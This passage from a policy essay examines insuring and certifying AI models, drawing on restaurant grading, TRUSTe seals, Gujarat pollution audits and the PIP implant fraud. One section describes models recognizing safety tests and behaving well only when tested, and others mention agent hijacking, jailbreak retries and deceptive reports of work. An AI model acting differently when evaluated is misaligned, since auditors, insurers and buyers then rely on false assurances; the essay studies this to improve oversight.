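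Armilla says it bases its prices partly on a technical evaluation, so a poorly behaved model could raise the premium. It also limits cover to $5 million per model and $25 million per customer.

Cowbell argues that model benchmarks alone are a poor way to judge AI risk. Two firms can use the same model, one to draft text that an employee reviews and the other to move money, and only the second is likely to have an expensive failure. Insurers therefore have good reason to look at how a firm uses AI, but the choice of model can still matter a lot for the same use. For example, an insurer covering agents that pay invoices should care that CAISI's 2025 tests found agents based on DeepSeek's models much easier to hijack than those based on leading US models.

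### Too few claims to learn from

A car insurer can use past claims to estimate what a crash will cost, but AI has produced few claims, and they vary widely in size. CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed over its chatbot with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Even a large insurer would learn slowly which models cause more harm. Suppose it covers 1,000 firms using a model that causes a serious failure at 0.5% of firms each year, and another 1,000 using a model that does so at 1%. It would expect five failures a year in the first group and ten in the second, and it would need more than two years of data before it could probably tell that difference from chance. Many of the firms would have moved to newer models by then.

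Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for claims data. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) summarizes a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that the scores do little to separate good risks from bad. When insurers can't judge a risk, the broker says, they usually charge more, cover less or both. That could make a less-scrutinized model more expensive to insure even if it is safe, which would give its developer a commercial reason to pay for tests.

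Insurers often can't see which model a customer uses. A firm can change models through a gateway in an afternoon, so it could spend most of the year using one that its insurer never assessed. A policy could require notice of such changes, but customers worry that an insurer will use what it learns to dispute a claim. Insurers also have a reason to avoid checking, according to Insurance Thought Leadership, because an insurer that finds a weakness and does nothing may be sued for it.

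CSIS wants the US standards agency NIST to run an anonymous database of AI incidents, modeled on the system that lets pilots report near misses. Schwarcz and Wolff would make reporting mandatory. That makes sense for the worst failures, since firms have the most reason to hide them.

### One model failing at many firms

An insurer can usually cover one customer's disaster with premiums from all the others. This works if disasters are mostly independent, but AI failures may not be when thousands of firms use the same model. Leung and colleagues consider this the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI.

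Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 0.5% chance a year of a $100 million failure, and charges each firm $500,000 a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects five a year, which its $500 million in premiums would cover, and would see more than 15 in fewer than one year in 10,000. If a single flaw would instead make all 1,000 firms fail together, the average loss is the same, but the insurer owes nothing in most years and $100 billion in one year out of 200, which bankrupts it.

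Insurers have a reason to avoid having too many customers on one model, because a single failure could bring enough claims at once to bankrupt them. A very popular model could therefore cost more to insure than an obscure one that is somewhat more likely to fail. If so, accurate premiums would sometimes push firms toward models that have had less scrutiny.

Private insurers also have limited money for such losses. CSIS cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, which is small compared with the claims against it. Governments have backed insurance for other risks of this kind, including nuclear accidents (the United States in 1957) and terrorism (Britain in 1993 and the United States in 2002).

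Kenneth Abraham is skeptical of regulation by insurance but more optimistic that insurers will cover AI. In May 2026, he and Catherine Sharkey argued that worries about insurability would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will develop as it did for cyber. They may be right about ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong price, but their argument is less reassuring about failures at thousands of firms at once.

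A government guarantee can also weaken the incentive insurance is meant to create. If the government covered losses above $50 million for free in the base example, the extra premium for the less-scrutinized model would fall from $500,000 to $250,000, and the firm would gain $200,000 a year by switching to it. AIUC's report instead outlines a system like the one for nuclear power, in which private insurers or developers would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would pay only the rest. This would keep more of the cost within the industry. But unless contributions to the fund depended on risk, developers that tested their models carefully would help pay for the failures of those that didn't.

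## Certification and independent audits

An insurer that can't tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one has to charge the same for both. Buyers can't tell them apart either. A certificate can solve this problem for insurers and buyers, because a qualified tester evaluates the model once and everyone else only has to check whether it passed.

In the base example, a firm that bears all the harm keeps its old model because the cheap one adds a 0.5% chance a year of a $100 million failure. Suppose a reliable auditor tests the cheap model and finds that the added risk is only 0.1% a year. The expected harm is then $100,000 a year instead of $500,000, and the firm gains $350,000 a year by switching, even after counting all the harm. Without the test, it would have kept the old model.

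The certificate makes no difference to a firm that bears only 20% of the harm. Switching gains the firm $350,000 a year if the extra risk is 0.5% and $430,000 if it is 0.1%, so it switches either way. Certificates therefore work best with liability, insurance or purchasing rules that give the firm a reason to consider them.

Developers can also gain from certification. In the earlier "lemons" example, buyers would pay only $4 for a tested model that cost $4.50 to supply, because they couldn't tell that it was worth $6. If buyers trust a certificate, the developer can charge up to $6, so it can stay in the market as long as certification costs less than $1.50 per sale.

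### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County inspected restaurants for years without requiring them to show customers the results. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and within a month the county voted to require a hygiene grade in every restaurant's window.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores and sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants before and after the change. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterward, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. The grades also raised inspection scores by about 5%. Jin and Leslie found 20% fewer hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which suggested that kitchens had become cleaner and that scores hadn't risen only because inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade cost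 a restaurant money.

The hospital result now looks doubtful. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the data to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California in the years before the grades. Illness then fell even in neighboring counties that didn't change their grading. In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell compared with central and northern California, but agreed that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant. The southern counties are the better comparison because they had the same outbreak.

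Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The grades probably changed where people ate, but without the hospital data it is hard to rule out that inspectors were lenient.

Some cities in the county let restaurants choose whether to display the card, and hygiene scores there improved almost as much as where display was required. Those restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory. But the result suggests that a standard format can produce much of the improvement without a requirement, perhaps because customers become suspicious of a restaurant that hides its card. A standard report on AI models could put similar pressure on developers that publish nothing.

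### Privacy seals that attracted worse websites

TRUSTe sold websites a seal to show visitors they could trust the site with their personal data. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, used automated tests to check about half a million popular sites for spam, spyware and similar problems. The tests came from a company that Edelman advised. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% failed, compared with 2.5% of sites without one.

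A seal is good news about a site only if

**P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)**

A seal should increase visitors' trust in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the seal, so visitors should have trusted a site less when they saw it.

TRUSTe relied mostly on what sites told it about themselves. It charged up to $7,999 a year for a seal and earned nothing from sites it rejected. From January 2003 on, it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised between 2006 and 2013 (FTC 2015). TRUSTe settled the case.

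The seal survived partly because its early members were good. None of the sites that held the seal in 1998 failed the tests, but 3.4% of those that held it in January 2006 did. Edelman judged the older members by their later behavior. If visitors learn slowly, bad sites can use the reputation that good ones built.

Some visitors also misunderstood what the seal covered. TRUSTe's rules were mainly about privacy policies and didn't limit how much email a site sent or prohibit spyware in its downloads. A buyer could make the same mistake with an AI certificate by assuming that a test of data protection also covers alignment.

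BBBOnLine, a competing seal program, examined applicants in more detail, and only 3 of its 287 sites failed. These numbers are too small to show that its sites were better than average, but they don't seem to have been worse. But the strict checks created a backlog, and BBBOnLine issued only 631 certificates before it stopped taking new applicants. AI auditors could face the same problem, since hundreds of models are on sale and developers replace them within months.

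### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to submit an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and some audits cost as little as $200, less than the cost of taking the measurements. Auditors had to renew their license every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose the license for false reports. Even so, the regulator rarely used the audits because it didn't believe them.

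Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly chose half of them for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
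- A separate agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the pollution standard, often with readings just below the limit. Such false reports fell by 80% under the new system. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people.

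Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. The regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped. Critics had often called for reforms that would fundamentally change auditors' incentives, but the researchers knew of no country that had adopted one, which suggests that such reforms are hard to pass.

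### The certified breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with European certification. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and the implant's design, which specified an approved silicone gel. From late 2002, PIP secretly filled many implants with a cheaper, unapproved gel.

According to the EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had anyone test the implants. PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants, according to the French Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), and the records would have revealed this.

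TÜV argued that it had no reason to be suspicious, because PIP's implants ruptured about as often as other companies' until late 2009. If so, patients and surgeons couldn't have discovered the problem from experience either. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that PIP had sold nearly a million defective implants by then, with an estimated 400,000 victims.

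PIP went bankrupt, so victims sued TÜV. The Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but had to act when they saw signs of a problem. The Cour de cassation ruled in 2023 that the missing gel purchases were such a sign. It upheld TÜV's liability but sent parts of the case back to a lower court. The risk of a similar judgment gives certifiers a reason to check more carefully, though this ruling came 13 years after the fraud ended.

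### What made certificates trustworthy

TRUSTe, the Gujarat auditors and TÜV all depended on money from the companies they certified, and all three approved companies they shouldn't have. But BBBOnLine also charged its members and did better, so who pays a certifier doesn't alone determine how reliable it is. The Gujarat auditors reported honestly once the factory could no longer fire them and someone repeated their measurements.

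These repeat measurements are probably the easiest part to copy. Gujarat already threatened to punish dishonest auditors, but the threat had little effect because almost nobody checked their readings. TÜV was allowed to make surprise visits but never did.

A good audit also has to reach someone who will act on it. In Los Angeles, years of inspections had no effect on where people ate until the results were posted in restaurant windows. In Gujarat, only the regulator needed to understand the audit report. Similarly, an AI audit too technical for most buyers could still be useful if an insurer or a government purchaser reads it.

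### What exists for AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages AI. To certify an organization, an auditor checks whether it has policies, assesses risks, assigns responsibility and reviews its own work. The standard sets no pass mark for a model's behavior, so a developer could hold the certificate and still sell a model that gives deceptive reports about its work. The certificate is rather like TÜV's approval of the quality system at PIP, the breast implant maker. Certification can still help a buyer judge whether a company is likely to notice and fix problems.

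The EU's AI Act goes further for the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the code expects them to evaluate their models, including openly licensed ones, simulate attacks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

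Less capable open-source models are exempt from most of the act's documentation duties, though their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A company that modifies a model takes on the developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Harvey's retraining of Kimi K3 for legal work probably wouldn't count.

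EU law sets separate duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that the EU had postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. The duties fall mainly on the company that sells the finished system. Once they apply, most sellers of systems such as hiring software will be able to assess their own systems, so buyers won't necessarily get an independent opinion.

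Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters named them in December 2026, in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies have to choose auditors before they know the minimum standards for their internal controls, which aren't due until January 31, 2027. They will also hire their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did.

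| Scheme | What it covers | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI at organizations that apply | Developers that don't apply, and the behavior of any particular model |
| EU code of practice | Testing of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of less capable models, and most firms that fine-tune a model |
| EU high-risk duties, from December 2027 | Finished systems for listed uses | Developers that sell only the underlying model, and sellers of systems for other uses |
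| White House Accord | Six American companies | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, Mistral and smaller American developers |

The Accord will therefore produce the most new evidence about developers that already publish a lot, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. SpaceX, whose AI business failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index, is the main exception.

AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents that comes with insurance, is open to companies that build on any developer's model. Certification covers only the agent a company submits, not other products built on the same model.

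### Models that recognize tests

An auditor has to stage dangerous situations and estimate how often they come up in real work, because it can't watch thousands of firms for years to learn whether a model causes a serious failure at 0.1% or 0.5% of them.

Suppose a firm's agent gets an opportunity to do serious damage once every ten years, on average, and the new model misuses 5% of these opportunities. The annual risk is 0.5%. Now suppose the model recognizes 80% of staged situations as tests and always behaves well in those. In effect, it has advance notice of most inspections, as PIP did. The auditor sees misconduct in only 1% of the tests and reports an annual risk of 0.1%. A firm that bears all the harm would switch to the new model because of this certificate and lose $50,000 a year on average.

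Both Chinese and American models recognize tests. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports results from Neo Research, a Singapore lab that put models in fictional situations threatening their goals or continued operation. On its measure of test recognition, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17%.

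DeepSeek's low score may not count in its favor. Its written reasoning showed that it recognized the fictional setting, but the researchers thought it reasoned too poorly to act on this consistently. If they are right, the problem will get worse as models improve.

A newer result supports this. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor", that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this without behaving differently, so the invented example is close to a worst case. An auditor can get some idea of whether behavior changes by comparing runs where the model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't. The auditor can also build tests from records of real work, which should be harder to recognize as tests than a story about blackmail.

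### Results that depend on how the auditor tests

Two auditors can also disagree about the same model because they test it differently. If a jailbreak has a 1% chance of working on each attempt, an auditor who tries it once will probably report that the model resisted, while one who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend fixing the number of attempts in advance and reporting results for one exact version of the model. They also cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. A certificate that leaves out the margin of error could rank one model above another when the difference is due to chance.

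The auditor's access matters too. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get days rather than weeks with a closed model, and can usually only send it prompts and read the answers. Two organizations had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU code asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

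| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The model's answers and minimal background information | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk |
| 2 | Some of the model's internal workings and substantial information | Significant jumps in capability |
| 3 | Full access, including the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive information | Step changes in capability, or when the release depends on the result |

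An open-weight model gives any auditor most of the technical access in level 3, with no deadline, but the auditor may still lack information about how the developer trained it.

### Weights that change after certification

A certificate for an open-weight model can include a checksum, a short code that anyone can calculate from the file and that changes if the weights do. A firm that downloads the model can use it to confirm that it has the certified version. Customers of a closed model have to trust the developer to tell them about changes. But a checksum doesn't cover the filters and reasoning settings a host uses, and Kimi K3's safety results differed several-fold between two hosts with different setups.

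Many firms will also fine-tune the weights, which can accidentally weaken safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. This is cheaper than a complete new audit, but it requires knowing which parts the change affected.

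An auditor could also fine-tune a model in several typical ways and report how much its behavior changes. A firm would then know whether the model tends to keep its good behavior after fine-tuning, but the firm would still have to test its own fine-tuned version.

### Matching the audit to the model or its use

Testing every model as thoroughly as the best ones would take far more auditors than exist, so most proposals set priorities. Tse and colleagues, from the safety organization Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, would match the level of scrutiny to a model's capability. Open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring. Models that match the best closed ones would get standard tests, and much weaker ones would need only simplified tests and industry self-regulation.

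This makes sense for the risk of misuse, because a model that adds little to what criminals can already get from other models does little extra damage, however badly its safeguards work. But the proposal is convenient for Z.ai, whose models have usually trailed the best closed ones by several months and might therefore escape the outside audits.

Capability is a worse guide to the harm a model could do at the firm that uses it, because that harm depends heavily on what the model may do without approval. The framework deliberately excludes loss of control from its risks, citing a lack of substantial evidence that releasing the weights makes it worse. That exclusion is reasonable for deciding whether to release a model, but a buyer still needs to know whether the model follows instructions.

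The EU's high-risk duties instead depend on how an AI system is used. This approach suits ordinary business harms better, but a list of uses always has gaps. The AI Act's list, for example, includes pricing life and health insurance but not handling insurance claims.

An auditor could test the base model once for problems that matter in almost every application, such as false reports of finished work. Application makers would then test their own instructions and tools, more thoroughly if an agent can move money or delete data. Firms would not each have to repeat the expensive tests of the base model.

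The timing of an audit matters more for open-weight models because a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first, then opened wider access through its API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. An outside auditor could work before a developer publishes the weights, while the developer can still fix what the auditor finds.

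### Who would pay to certify a free model

The developer of a closed model can recover the cost of an audit through its prices. When a model's weights are free, much of the benefit goes to companies that didn't pay for the audit. Suppose an audit costs $1 million and would earn each of the 20 companies hosting the model an extra $200,000. Together they would gain $4 million, but none would pay for the audit alone, because its rivals sell the same weights and could advertise the same result.

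The developer might pay for an audit if it also sells access to the model, as Moonshot and DeepSeek do. It would then choose its own auditor, and some of the benefit would still go to competing hosts. A host has a better reason to pay for tests of its own settings and filters, since a rival with a different setup couldn't honestly claim the result.

Governments already pay for some tests, such as CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, and buyers can read the results for free. But government testers have mostly not tested for alignment properties. They may also have political interests, so foreign buyers have a reason to want a second opinion.

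Insurers could share the cost of audits, as fire insurers did with Underwriters Laboratories. Auditing a model would be worth the money only if they insured enough of its users.

A small fee on model use could also fund a central pool like the one in Gujarat. A fee of one cent per million tokens would have raised $410,000 from the 41 trillion tokens DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed on OpenRouter in one October week. At that rate, the fee would take less than four weeks to fund a jailbreak search as large as OpenAI's for GPT-5.6, which cost roughly $1.4 million by the earlier estimate.

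The pool could assign auditors at random, pay them a fixed price and have someone else repeat a fifth of their tests. However, firms that run the weights on their own computers would avoid the fee. Models with few users would also raise almost nothing, so the pool would have to pay for their audits partly with money from popular models.
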